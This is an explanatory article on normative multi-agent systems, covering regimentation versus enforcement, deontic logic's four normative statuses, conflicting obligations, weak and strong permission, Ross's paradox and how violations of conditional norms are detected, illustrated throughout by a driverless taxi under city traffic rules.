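# Norm violation in multi-agent systems: obligation, permission, prohibition and what it means for an artificial agent to disobey

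## Norms for software agents: rules that can be broken

A norm is a rule about how an agent ought to behave, and an agent can break it. Speed limits, library due dates and the rule that passengers buy a ticket before boarding a train are all norms. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have studied how such rules might govern programs and robots as well as people. The resulting field is called normative multi-agent systems, and much of it concerns what should happen when an agent does what a rule forbids.

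The word "agent" has a fairly settled meaning in computer science. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, returns to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent as a computing system that sits in an environment and can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. It is autonomous in that it chooses its actions without a person directing each one, and flexible in that it reacts promptly to changes, takes the initiative towards its goals and deals with other agents. Botti's simplest example is a thermostat. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, discusses a much more complex one, a self-driving car, which controls its own speed and steering but has to anticipate pedestrians, weather and other vehicles outside its control. A multi-agent system is a set of agents, which may include people, that interact in a shared environment,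 sometimes as partners and sometimes as rivals.

When agents share a road or a marketplace, each agent's actions affect the others, and norms help keep order. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define a norm as a rule that prescribes what is obligatory, permissible, impermissible or omissible (may be left undone) in a given situation. They use "institutions" to mean the special agents or software frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms. A city's traffic authority, with its cameras and fines office, is an institution in this sense.

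Norms do not physically prevent anyone from breaking them. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) groups them with money and ownership, which exist because the members of a society jointly accept them. A speed limit, unlike a wall, affects a car only through what drivers, or the makers of driving software, do about it. Andrighetto and colleagues therefore describe norms as soft constraints, meaning that agents can still violate them and the system has to detect violations and respond.

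Slavkovik and colleagues use several versions of a case in which a driverless taxi is in a zone with a 50 km/h limit. The taxi's maker wrote the driving software, its owner earns money from the rides, and a passenger wants to get somewhere. The city is the institution, because it sets the limit and issues the fines. In three of the versions, the taxi could be driving at the same speed for different reasons. In one, the road is empty and dry, visibility is good, and the taxi speeds only to arrive sooner. In another, the passenger is in a medical emergency. In the third, the taxi always drives above the limit, whatever the limit is, because its owner wants to show everyone that they are rich enough to ignore the law.

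### A speed limiter or a fine

The city could hold the taxi to 50 km/h by requiring a speed limiter. The car would look up the limit for its position, and the drive system would ignore any command to exceed it. Researchers call this regimentation, which means making the forbidden action impossible. The city could instead put up cameras and send a fine when the taxi speeds. This is enforcement, in which the action stays possible and the institution responds to violations.

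Enforcement demands more of the institution than regimentation does, because the institution has to notice the violation and respond in a way that matters to somebody. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues illustrate the first requirement in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* with a railway station. The operator can fine people without tickets only if it can detect them, whereas a gate keeps them out. They add that regimentation, such as the gate, drastically reduces the agents' autonomy.

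A system can also combine the two, and Dastani and colleagues built a small programming language that does. In their station example, a passenger agent can enter the platform, buy a ticket or board a train. The program separates "brute facts", such as the passenger being on the platform without a ticket, from "institutional facts", such as a violation having occurred. "Counts-as" rules derive the institutional facts from the brute ones. Standing on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation, which a sanction rule punishes with a 10-euro fine. Sitting in the train without a ticket counts as a special kind of violation that the language never allows to occur.

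Whenever the passenger attempts an action, the program works out what state the station would be in afterwards and applies the counts-as rules to the result. If the special violation appears there, the program blocks the action. Otherwise it allows the action and adds any fine that is due. A passenger who walks onto the platform without a ticket therefore pays 10 euros and can still buy a ticket and travel, while one who tries to board without a ticket is stopped. None of this requires knowing how the passenger agent reasons. The city could treat the taxi the same way, with fines for speeds between 50 and 70 km/h and a limiter that cuts in at 70.

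Limiters and gates suit prohibitions. Obligations are harder to regiment, because blocking an action is easier than producing one. If a taxi must pull over for an ambulance, for example, something has to make it pull over. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, note that an agent may fail to perform even the only action open to it, at least where outsiders built the agent. Gates can also fail. Andrighetto and colleagues observe that a determined traveller can break the barrier of a metro station, so in physical settings regimentation usually makes violations rare and difficult rather than strictly impossible.

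### Why designers leave norms breakable

Derakhshan and colleagues ask why people who design software systems, who have far more control than legislators do, would ever let an agent violate a norm. They answer that norms can conflict, that the right choice between them depends on the situation and the agents involved, and that a designer may be unable to settle every such choice in advance.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue more broadly that a list of constraints can feasibly cover every desirable and undesirable situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, the interaction of many agents produces behaviour that nobody planned, people disagree about what is desirable, and conditions change over time. Writing exceptions into a speed limiter creates further problems. If the maker lets the car exceed 50 km/h when the passenger is in a medical emergency, the car has to recognise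 an emergency, and passengers have a reason to fake one. The next exception, perhaps for a lorry closing in from behind, needs its own clause and its own sensor. Enforcement through fines still requires judgement, but the city can make it later, after looking at the hospital record.

Some exceptions to norms are hard to dispute. Derakhshan and colleagues describe a British driver who finds the left side of the road covered by a landslip. The sensible course is to pass carefully on the right rather than drive into the rubble or wait for a crew to clear it. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, lists the inability to allow for emergencies as a drawback of regimentation, and also gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that the importance of a norm becomes apparent when people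 decide to violate it. In their example, everyone accepts that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth, and this acceptance reveals the values behind the speed limit.

Another argument for rules that can be broken is that a system's designers may not control how its agents are built. Early multi-agent systems mostly served one organisation or a closed circle of partners, such as a group of national insurers settling motor claims across borders. Open systems admit any agent that can connect to them, and Derakhshan and colleagues warn their designers to expect malicious aims, odd decision procedures and bugs. Similarly, a city's traffic cameras work on every car, including visiting cars whose software the city cannot rewrite. *Institutional AI* (2026) also concludes from two decades of research that coordination among autonomous agents needs explicit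 institutions that operate independently of how the individual agents were built.

Regimenting agents from the inside is impractical when their internals are unknown, but an online platform can still regiment them from the outside by blocking their actions. Electronic institutions, a family of systems from the Spanish artificial intelligence research institute IIIA, do this with internal agents ("governors") that filter whatever outside agents try to do. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that operators may replace norms with constraints simply because restricting people is easier in a digital environment than in a physical one, and that removing the possibility of violation may infringe basic rights and make society less safe. Operators would also lose information, because frequent disobedience can be a symptom of a badly designed set of norms. A city that fits every car with a limiter will not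 find out from its violation records that one of its speed limits makes no sense.

### Where prevention is safer than punishment

A fine is imposed after the speeding, so it does not help a pedestrian the taxi has already hit. Enforcement makes most sense where the institution can tolerate or repair the harm, and regimentation where it can do neither. Sifakis classes collision avoidance as an "invariant goal", a constraint that the car must satisfy at every moment, and says that safety-critical systems must keep their failure rate to about one per hundred million hours of operation. Fines alone are poorly suited to achieving so low a rate.

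Dignum and Dignum, who defend breakable norms, also give an argument for prevention. An agent that takes an unwanted action can do more damage than one that takes no action, because other agents may build on the result and the user may not notice until many steps later. Somebody then has to work out which actions to undo. An agent that stops and asks avoids this problem. Andrighetto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can also fail if the institution misses too many violations or agents find ways to block the sanction.

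California regulates driverless cars with both instruments. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes how police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The regulations also let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and manufacturers must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The department can restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it.

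In November 2026 the department ordered Waymo, a robotaxi company, to stop all driving on California freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States, having previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Whether a rule is regimented depends on the agent. Such an order is still a norm for the company, which could in principle defy the department and face the consequences, but it is a constraint for a car whose software no longer offers any freeway route.

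The station program roughly follows the rule of regimenting the norms that guard against grave harm and enforcing the rest. This rule is harder to apply when obeying such a norm can also cause grave harm. A limiter that cuts in at 70 km/h protects pedestrians on every trip, but on a rare one it may dangerously delay a patient's treatment. Which risk is larger depends on how often such emergencies occur and how well the car drives at speed, and designers can't work out either from a general argument about norms.

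### Where the field came from

The oldest source of work on breakable rules for software agents is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951. It lets a logician state without contradiction that the taxi ought to stay below 50 km/h and that it is doing 70. Writers of computer specifications long had no way to do this. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006), Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen quote a 1993 complaint by John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa that specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so could not express what should happen if it occurred anyway.

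In 1993, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed that law, computer systems and many organisations are all normative systems, meaning sets of interacting agents whose behaviour is governed by norms. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, largely accepts this view but notes that people can still commit an act that a lawyer calls forbidden, whereas in computing the word commonly means that the act will not take place, as when a firewall drops a packet.

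Multi-agent systems grew out of the distributed artificial intelligence of the 1980s and gained its own conferences and standards as a field in the 1990s. Some early work on norms built the rules into the agents, including the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 1992. According to Dastani and colleagues, ISLANDER and AMELI, the tools for specifying and running electronic institutions, relied on regimentation throughout. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised a symposium on normative multi-agent systems in 2005. Under the definition they published a year later, agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the normative system specifies how far agents can change those norms. Seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, followed in 2007, 2009 and 2012.

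Agents built on large language models have made the question practical. They now act for different owners in shared environments that no single designer controls, and one owner's agent can harm another's interests. Researchers dispute how much of the older work applies to these agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the field's definition assumes someone designed the agents' cognitive mechanism, which is not true of language models. But Boella and colleagues had written that their definition assumes nothing about an agent's internal workings, so the objection applies more to the detailed models of how agents reason about norms than to the definition itself. Slavkovik and colleagues also do not assume that an agent's internal architecture is known. Their institution relies on the agent's observed behaviour, the surrounding circumstances and any reasons the agent gives.

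## Obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible: how the four statuses fit together

Under a norm, an act is obligatory if the agent must do it, permissible if the agent may do it, impermissible if the agent must not do it, and omissible if the agent may leave it undone. Suppose under a city's traffic rules a driverless taxi must pull over for an ambulance, must not drive at 60 km/h in a 50 zone, and may reach the station by either the riverside road or the high street.

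Logicians most often define the other three statuses in terms of obligation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains. An act is permissible if leaving it undone is not obligatory, impermissible if leaving it undone is obligatory, and omissible if doing it is not obligatory. In symbols, O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", P(p) means "it is permissible that p", and ¬ means "not", where p is a sentence such as "the taxi pulls over".

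| Status of p | Starting from obligation | Starting from permission |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O(p) | ¬P(¬p) |
| Permissible | ¬O(¬p) | P(p) |
| Impermissible | O(¬p) | ¬P(p) |
| Omissible | ¬O(p) | P(¬p) |

The definitions could equally well start from prohibition or omissibility. Von Wright's 1951 system started from permission (Pigozzi and van der Torre 2017, *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*). Fourteenth-century philosophers already had the equivalences, having modelled obligation on necessity and permission on possibility (Hilpinen and McNamara 2012, *Deontic Logic*). Leibniz later described the permitted as what is possible, and the obligatory as what is necessary, for a good person to do.

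An act that is both permissible and omissible is optional. Tradition then sorts all acts into three classes, the obligatory, the optional and the impermissible. Each of the taxi's acts falls into one of them:

| Act of the taxi | Obligatory | Permissible | Impermissible | Omissible | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling over for the ambulance | yes | yes | no | no | obligatory |
| Taking the riverside road | no | yes | no | yes | optional |
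| Driving at 60 km/h | no | no | yes | yes | impermissible |

To fill in the last row, let p be "the taxi drives at 60 km/h". The city requires ¬p, so p is impermissible and therefore not permissible. The city does not require p, so p is omissible.

An optional act can still matter. The taxi may be free to wait or not wait for a cyclist who has no right of way, though waiting would be kind. "Obligatory" is also stronger than the "ought" of ordinary advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling someone that they can skip a meeting but ought to attend. This advice is sensible, but it would be contradictory if "ought" meant "obligatory", because attending would be both omissible and not omissible.

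### Acceptable worlds

Standard deontic logic, the most studied system in the field, adds three principles to propositional logic. First, if it is obligatory that q is true whenever p is, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory. Second, if p is obligatory, then ¬p is not obligatory. Third, every logical truth is obligatory. For example, it is obligatory that the taxi either pulls over or does not pull over, an obligation that cannot be violated. Few logicians defend the third principle for its own sake, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

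Logicians explain what O(p) means using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world happens in them. A sentence is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if true in at least one, impermissible if true in none, and omissible if false in at least one.

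Suppose the taxi is doing 70 km/h along the riverside road, and only two worlds are acceptable: one where it takes the riverside road at 50, and one where it takes the high street at 50. Keeping to the limit is obligatory because the taxi does so in both acceptable worlds, while the riverside route is optional because the taxi takes it in only one. The actual world is not one of the acceptable worlds, so the taxi can break the limit there and still be obliged to keep to it. If p means that the taxi keeps to the limit, the logic expresses this violation as O(p) together with ¬p.

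Obligation differs from necessity because an obligation can be violated. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but the matching principle for obligation, "if p is obligatory, then p is true", cannot hold. If it did, O(p) and ¬p would contradict each other, and a taxi doing 70 would be proof that it had no obligation to drive slower. In terms of possible worlds, the principle would make every world acceptable by its own standards, whatever happened in it. The companion principle, "if p is true, then p is permissible", fails for the same reason.

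This account of obligation is crude because it divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable, so a taxi speeding at 55 on an empty road counts the same as one speeding at 120 past a school. The account also represents contrary-to-duty obligations poorly, since these arise only once an agent has violated another norm.

### When two obligations conflict

The division into three classes depends on the second principle of standard deontic logic, that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. By definition, every act is obligatory, impermissible or optional, because "optional" means neither obligatory nor impermissible. But the definitions allow an act to be both obligatory and impermissible, so the classes are mutually exclusive only if we assume that obligations never conflict.

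Suppose one rule requires every car to stop at once when an ambulance comes up behind it, and another forbids stopping in front of the fire station. If an ambulance comes up behind a taxi that is passing the fire station, stopping is both obligatory and impermissible, so the taxi breaks one of the rules whether or not it stops. By the definitions, stopping is impermissible because not stopping is obligatory, and it is not omissible because stopping is obligatory.

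Standard deontic logic treats this situation as a contradiction, and deleting the principle against conflicts makes matters worse. The rest of the logic still combines the two obligations into a single obligation to stop and not stop. A contradiction implies every sentence, and in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the taxi is obliged to do everything, including drive into the river. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, no world satisfies both rules, so there are no acceptable worlds, and every sentence is trivially true in all of them.

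They can block it by no longer combining obligations, by no longer treating the logical consequences of an obligation as obligatory, or by using a logic in which contradictions do not imply everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that each remedy also blocks good reasoning. For example, if a woman has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones, she may also be obligated to visit Tom and to give him a letter if she visits. She should give him the letter, since her promises about Jones are irrelevant to it, but none of the three remedies allows that conclusion. Some newer systems suspend the usual principles only for the obligations that actually conflict.

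Philosophers disagree about whether such conflicts exist. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe one camp that denies it, arguing that norms exist to direct behaviour and that two norms nobody can obey together fail to do so. On this view, the taxi has only one real obligation, and we can find it by looking more closely or by ranking the rules. The other camp thinks that conflicts are everywhere. In one of its examples, United States anti-terror law required SWIFT, the international payments network, to disclose customer information that European law required it to keep confidential.

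Pigozzi and van der Torre show how a logic can support both views. The logic first finds the largest sets of norms that the agent could satisfy together. The taxi has two such sets, one with the ambulance rule and the speed limit, and one with the fire station rule and the speed limit. If "obligatory" means that at least one set requires the act, then stopping and not stopping are both obligatory, but doing both at once is not. If it means that every set requires the act, then only obeying the speed limit is obligatory, and stopping is optional. The second reading preserves the three classes, but it gives the taxi no guidance about whether to stop.

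Anyone who has to record violations has a reason to side with the second camp. Hilpinen and McNamara report an argument by the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin that a legislator can enact two incompatible norms. "The code requires stopping here" and "the code forbids stopping here" can then both be true as reports of what the code contains. Whatever the taxi does, it violates one of those norms, and a logic that treats the situation as impossible cannot represent this. The three classes describe a code without conflicts, but real traffic codes may contain them. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, accordingly let an act be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and have the agent choose the option whose violations have the lowest total weight.

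### Which statuses an agent can violate

An agent violates an obligation by not doing the required act, and a prohibition by doing the forbidden one. Calling an act permissible or omissible means only that some obligation is absent, so an agent cannot violate either status. The taxi may take the riverside road, and it breaks no rule by taking or avoiding it.

Failing to act and acting wrongly call for different safeguards. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built a dialogue agent that checks each of its plans against what a user has told it. In their example, Karli, a user, says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children. The agent treats this as only a permission, because its norms filter existing plans and never prompt new ones. The filter can stop the agent from doing what Karli has forbidden, but it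 cannot make the agent tell the children anything, so the agent may fail to fulfill an obligation without triggering the filter.

An agent cannot violate its own permission, but other people can infringe it. How they can do so depends on what comes with the permission. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright (1963) distinguishes three cases. If the city merely tolerates taxis waiting in a certain bay, it will not interfere with them, but it does not undertake to protect them from anyone else. If it also forbids others to prevent them from waiting there, the taxis have a right. If it orders somebody to make the waiting possible, for example by keeping the bay free, they have a claim. A van driver who blocks the bay does no wrong under a mere toleration. Under a right, the driver violates the prohibition on blocking the bay, which the city addressed to the driver,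 rather than the permission it gave the taxis.

The city might also permit taxis to wait in the bay and then fine one for waiting there. Von Wright considers treating a permission as a promise by the authority not to interfere. On that view, the city would be breaking a prohibition it had imposed on itself. He finds this attractive but doubts that anyone can literally command themselves, and he leaves the question open.

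### Permission by silence

Circling the block empty between rides may be cheaper for a driverless taxi than paying for parking. Suppose the city wrote its traffic rules when every car had a driver, and no rule mentions empty cars. Circling is then permissible in the sense that nothing forbids it, but the city has never decided to allow it.

Von Wright calls an act weakly permitted if it is not forbidden. An act is strongly permitted if the authority has also considered it and decided to allow it, or if the permission follows from other norms that the authority has issued. He had earlier held that permission is simply the absence of a prohibition, but he gave this up because nobody can list every kind of act in advance, and new kinds appear as skills and ways of life change. He concludes that a weak permission is not a norm. In *Directives and Norms* (1968), the Danish legal philosopher Alf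 Ross disputed von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of an obligation.

Standard deontic logic cannot express this distinction. It defines the permissible as whatever is not forbidden, so circling counts as permissible, and every act has a status even if no one has thought about it. If logicians add an operator that means "according to this code", they can say that the code neither forbids nor permits circling, which is a fair description of the city's rules.

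The difference matters when someone tries to introduce a ban. If circling is only weakly permitted, the city can forbid it tomorrow without contradicting anything it has said. If a national law expressly permits circling, a city ban would conflict with that law. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite Bulygin's observation that a lower authority cannot prohibit what a higher one has permitted. An express permission can also protect acts that it does not mention. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) counts an act as dynamically permitted if prohibiting it would block the exercise of some explicit permission. For example, if a national licence lets taxis collect passengers at the station, driving down the only road there is dynamically permitted, and a town that closed that road to taxis would undermine the licence.

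An institution can also adopt a general rule for acts that its norms do not mention, such as the rule that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. Von Wright treats this rule as a separate norm that a code may or may not contain, not as part of the meaning of "permitted". If the city adopts it, the city has allowed the taxi to circle.

The opposite rule is that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, and von Wright shows that it contradicts itself unless it is restricted. The city has expressly permitted neither circling the block nor refraining from circling. If everything without a permission is forbidden, both are forbidden, yet the taxi cannot avoid doing one or the other. The rule works if it covers only acts, not omissions. Circling is then forbidden and refraining is permitted.

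Olson and colleagues build both defaults into their logic and choose between them based on what is at stake. They recommend forbidding sensitive acts by default, such as sharing a user's information, and allowing simple ones by default, such as walking or sitting. When forbidding is the default, the agent treats an act as impermissible unless it can prove that the user permits it. Their norms apply only to acts, not to omissions, so they avoid von Wright's contradiction.

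Whether the circling taxi violates a norm depends on the default for acts the rules don't mention. If such acts are permitted, the taxi violates nothing, even if the neighbours complain. Under a default prohibition, it violates a norm even though no official wrote one with empty cars in mind. This default guards against harmful acts that nobody foresaw, but it also forbids harmless ones until someone permits them.

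### Ross's paradox

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Alf Ross showed in 1941 that this can have odd results. "I post the letter" implies "I post the letter or burn it", so someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it, and can fulfil this second obligation by burning the letter.

The taxi can run into the same difficulty. If it ought to take its passenger to the hospital, then it ought to take him to the hospital or leave him on the motorway. If it leaves him on the motorway, it violates the original obligation but fulfils the derived one. Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, points out that once a single imperative exists, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived ones. If a city scored taxis by the number of obligations they fulfilled, and its software counted derived obligations too,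 the scores would not show which taxis behaved well.

Some logicians think the paradox is harmless. On one reading that Hansen discusses, "p is obligatory" means only that p has to be true if all the demands are to be met. Taking the passenger to the hospital or leaving him on the motorway is obligatory in that sense, because meeting the demand makes the whole "or" sentence true, but making that sentence true is not enough to meet the demand. This defence works when the question is what full compliance involves, but it does not justify giving credit for partial compliance, because fulfilling a derived obligation may bring the agent no closer to doing what the norm requires.

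Hilpinen and McNamara describe a problem for the same principle from long before Ross, in an example by Stephen Langton, who was born in 1150. A man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick, but a man who wishes to visit his sick father does not necessarily wish his father to be sick. If we replace "wishes" with "ought", the principle implies that if the man ought to visit his sick father, then his father ought to be sick.

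"Or" causes a different problem for permissions. A sign that says taxis may wait in bay A or bay B normally implies that they may wait in either. Standard deontic logic does not allow this inference, and adding it without restriction makes everything permissible. If a taxi may wait in bay A, the standard rules already imply that it may wait in bay A or block the fire station, and the added inference would then let it block the fire station. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* calls this "permission explosion".

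The philosopher Sven Danielsson proposed repairing the principle by allowing the inference from "you must do A and B" to "you must do A" only if A and B are independent alternatives. This blocks Ross's original derivation, but Hansen shows that the paradox returns if the agent has one further, unrelated obligation, such as to write the letter.

Engesser and Ciabattoni go further and allow obligations only over simple contents, so nobody can write down an obligation to post or burn the letter. Their restriction follows the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which understood each command as having a single goal. It also excludes some sensible norms. For example, a city could not express an order for the taxi's owner to pay a fine or contest it in court as an obligation with two alternatives. It would have to introduce "responding to the fine" as a separate act.

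## When a norm applies, when it is violated, and what is owed afterwards

A 50 km/h speed limit covers every car in the city, including those parked in garages. Before the city can fine a taxi for speeding, it has to establish that the limit applied to the taxi at that moment and that the taxi exceeded it. A program can make these checks if its designers split each norm into parts that it can test separately.

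### From a general norm to a norm instance

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, write a conditional norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. Suppose the city has two norms for driverless taxis, with O marking an obligation and F a prohibition:

- Speed norm: (in the zone, F(faster than 50 km/h), out of the zone, 100-euro fine)
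- Report norm: (a trip ends, O(report on that trip filed), 24 hours after the trip ended, 200-euro fine)

For a prohibition, the "deadline" is when the ban lapses. The notation omits the addressee, here any driverless taxi, so a designer has to add one if different agents have different duties.

Neither norm requires anything of a particular taxi until the facts satisfy its condition. If a taxi ends a trip at 09:30 on Monday, that fact and the report norm together produce a norm instance: this taxi must file a report on this trip by 09:30 on Tuesday. This step is called detachment because it separates the obligation from its condition.

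Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, describe an online marketplace where a seller must supply an order within 48 hours of receiving acknowledgement of payment. The rule mentions no dates, but an acknowledgement at noon on Tuesday creates a duty to supply that order by noon on Thursday. They want the program to keep the name of the general rule attached to each such duty. A seller that learns only that it missed the Thursday deadline does not know which rule it broke, so it is harder for it to do better next time. They also want the program to record when each rule was enacted and repealed, because an agent cannot violate a norm that is not in force. If the city abolished the report norm on Sunday, a trip that ends on Monday creates no duty to report.

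Researchers differ on what happens to a norm if its condition stops being true. Under Alechina and colleagues' definition, a detached norm persists until the agent obeys or violates it. In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum let an obligation lapse when its condition no longer holds. Under their rule, the city should make the report norm depend on a condition that stays true, such as "a trip has ended". If the norm depended on the taxi standing at the drop-off point, the taxi could cancel its duty by driving away.

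Deadlines also need care when actions take time. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe an agent that plans disaster relief after an earthquake. Once the agent detects shocks, a norm forbids building a shelter within 3 time units. Shams and colleagues allow two readings of such a ban: the agent must not start the action within the period, or must not both start and finish it. On the second reading, nobody could violate this norm, because building a shelter takes 4 units. The report norm raises a similar question about a taxi whose upload is half done when the 24 hours run out.

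### Deadlines and standing requirements

The taxi obeys the report norm if it files the report before the deadline, and violates it if the deadline arrives first. The order is reversed for the speed norm, which the taxi obeys if it leaves the zone before exceeding 50 and violates if it exceeds 50 first.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) calls a duty like the report norm an achievement obligation, because doing the required thing once is enough. A maintenance obligation requires something to be true the whole time. The speed norm is a maintenance obligation, since forbidding the taxi to exceed 50 amounts to obliging it to stay at or below 50.

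Suppose an obligation to make p true is in force from step n to step m of a process. The two tests are then:

- The agent violates an achievement obligation if p is false at every step from n to m.
- The agent violates a maintenance obligation if p is false at one or more steps from n to m.

These tests determine when a violation occurs. A single reading of 62 km/h establishes that the taxi has violated the speed norm, even if it drives perfectly for the rest of its visit. The taxi can't violate the report norm before the deadline, because it can still comply. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues stress that a violation occurs when the allowed reaction time has passed, not when the norm becomes active. They note that theoretical work often expects agents to fulfil an obligation as soon as it arises, which real agents can't do because they need time to notice it and respond.

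Governatori finds these kinds of obligation in Australia's 2012 telecommunications code. A supplier must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, which is an achievement obligation. While a complaint about a disputed amount remains unresolved, the supplier may not take credit management action over that amount, which is a maintenance obligation. The supplier must immediately acknowledge a complaint made by telephone. Governatori calls this a punctual obligation because it is in force for a single step, so the supplier either complies at that step or violates the obligation.

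An agent can fulfil some achievement obligations early. For example, Australian law requires people to report certain movements of physical currency before they take place. But nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, and a taxi cannot report on a trip that has not ended. A program that ignores this difference makes mistakes. Akinkunmi and Babalola point out that if a norm requires only a certain kind of act before the deadline, a similar act from the past can discharge it. A taxi could then satisfy Monday's duty with Sunday's report, which is why the report norm specifies a report "on that trip".

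Governatori calls an obligation perdurant if it still holds after it has been violated. A supplier that misses the two-day limit, for example, has broken the code but still has to acknowledge the complaint. Under Alechina and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a norm instance ends once the agent has violated it, so a city that uses this definition and still wants the late report has to write another norm requiring it. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) gives each combination of these features a separate symbol, so a designer has to decide whether early fulfilment counts and whether the duty continues after its deadline.

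### Violation as a property of a path

Whether a parked taxi with an unfiled report has violated the report norm depends on when its trip ended. It has violated the norm if the trip ended 25 hours ago but not if it ended an hour ago, even though the taxi's position, speed and files could be identical in both cases.

Alechina and colleagues therefore judge conditional norms on paths. A path is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where each state lists what is true at one moment. The agent violates an obligation at state sₖ if all of the following hold:

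- The deadline has arrived at sₖ and the required thing is not true there.
- The norm's condition was true at sₖ or at some earlier state sᵢ.
- From sᵢ up to the state before sₖ, the deadline had not arrived and the required thing was not true.

A prohibition is violated at sₖ if the forbidden thing is true there, the ban has not yet lapsed, and the same other requirements are met. The test depends only on the path up to sₖ, so later events cannot change the result. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) therefore represents a norm by the set of all paths that violate it.

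Violations of some norms can be detected without knowing what happened earlier. Dastani and colleagues' railway station program, for example, could classify a single state as a violation. When history does matter, a designer can store the relevant part in the state, for example by giving each taxi a counter of hours since its last trip. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend such a record for an auction house where buyers must bid at least once before leaving. Keeping a yes-or-no entry for each buyer takes much less work than searching the logs of every auction round.

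Researchers have disagreed about whether temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", can express norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) raises the problem that achievement obligations seem to need "eventually", which is already used for permissions. Alechina and colleagues reply that this shows only that "obligatory" does not mean "always true" and "permitted" does not mean "eventually true".

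They return to the earlier paper's example, a rule against collecting personal information without a court's authorisation. Destroying the information before anyone accesses it excuses the illegal collection. A formula can sort the possible histories into those with authorisation, those with illegal collection followed by destruction, which are "weakly compliant", and those with illegal collection and no destruction, which are violations. A monitor only has to sort histories this way, so it can use temporal logic without translating the word "obligatory".

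### Two norms over two days

The table follows one taxi under the speed norm and the report norm. The city checks its speed once a minute.

| Time | Event | Speed norm | Report norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Passenger boards outside the zone | inactive | inactive |
| 09:10 | Taxi enters the zone at 45 km/h | active | inactive |
| 09:20 | Taxi leaves the zone, never having exceeded 50 | fulfilled | inactive |
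| 09:30 | Trip ends | inactive | active, due Tuesday 09:30 |
| 14:00 | Taxi enters the zone again, empty, at 48 km/h | active | active |
| 14:05 | Taxi reaches 62 km/h | violated | active |
| 14:06 | Taxi is back at 48 km/h | active again | active |
| 14:15 | Taxi leaves the zone | fulfilled since 14:06 | active |
| Tuesday 09:29 | No report yet | inactive | active |
| 09:30 | Still no report | inactive | violated |
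| 11:00 | Taxi files the report | inactive | violated, report late |

The speed norm becomes active again at 14:06 because its condition is "in the zone", which is still true. If the taxi had also been speeding at 14:06, the city would have counted a second violation. If the condition had been "enters the zone", the norm would have detached only once, at 14:00, and ended with the violation at 14:05. The taxi could then have driven at 90 for the next ten minutes without violating anything. The wording of the condition therefore affects how many fines the owner gets and whether the taxi has any reason to slow down after the first.

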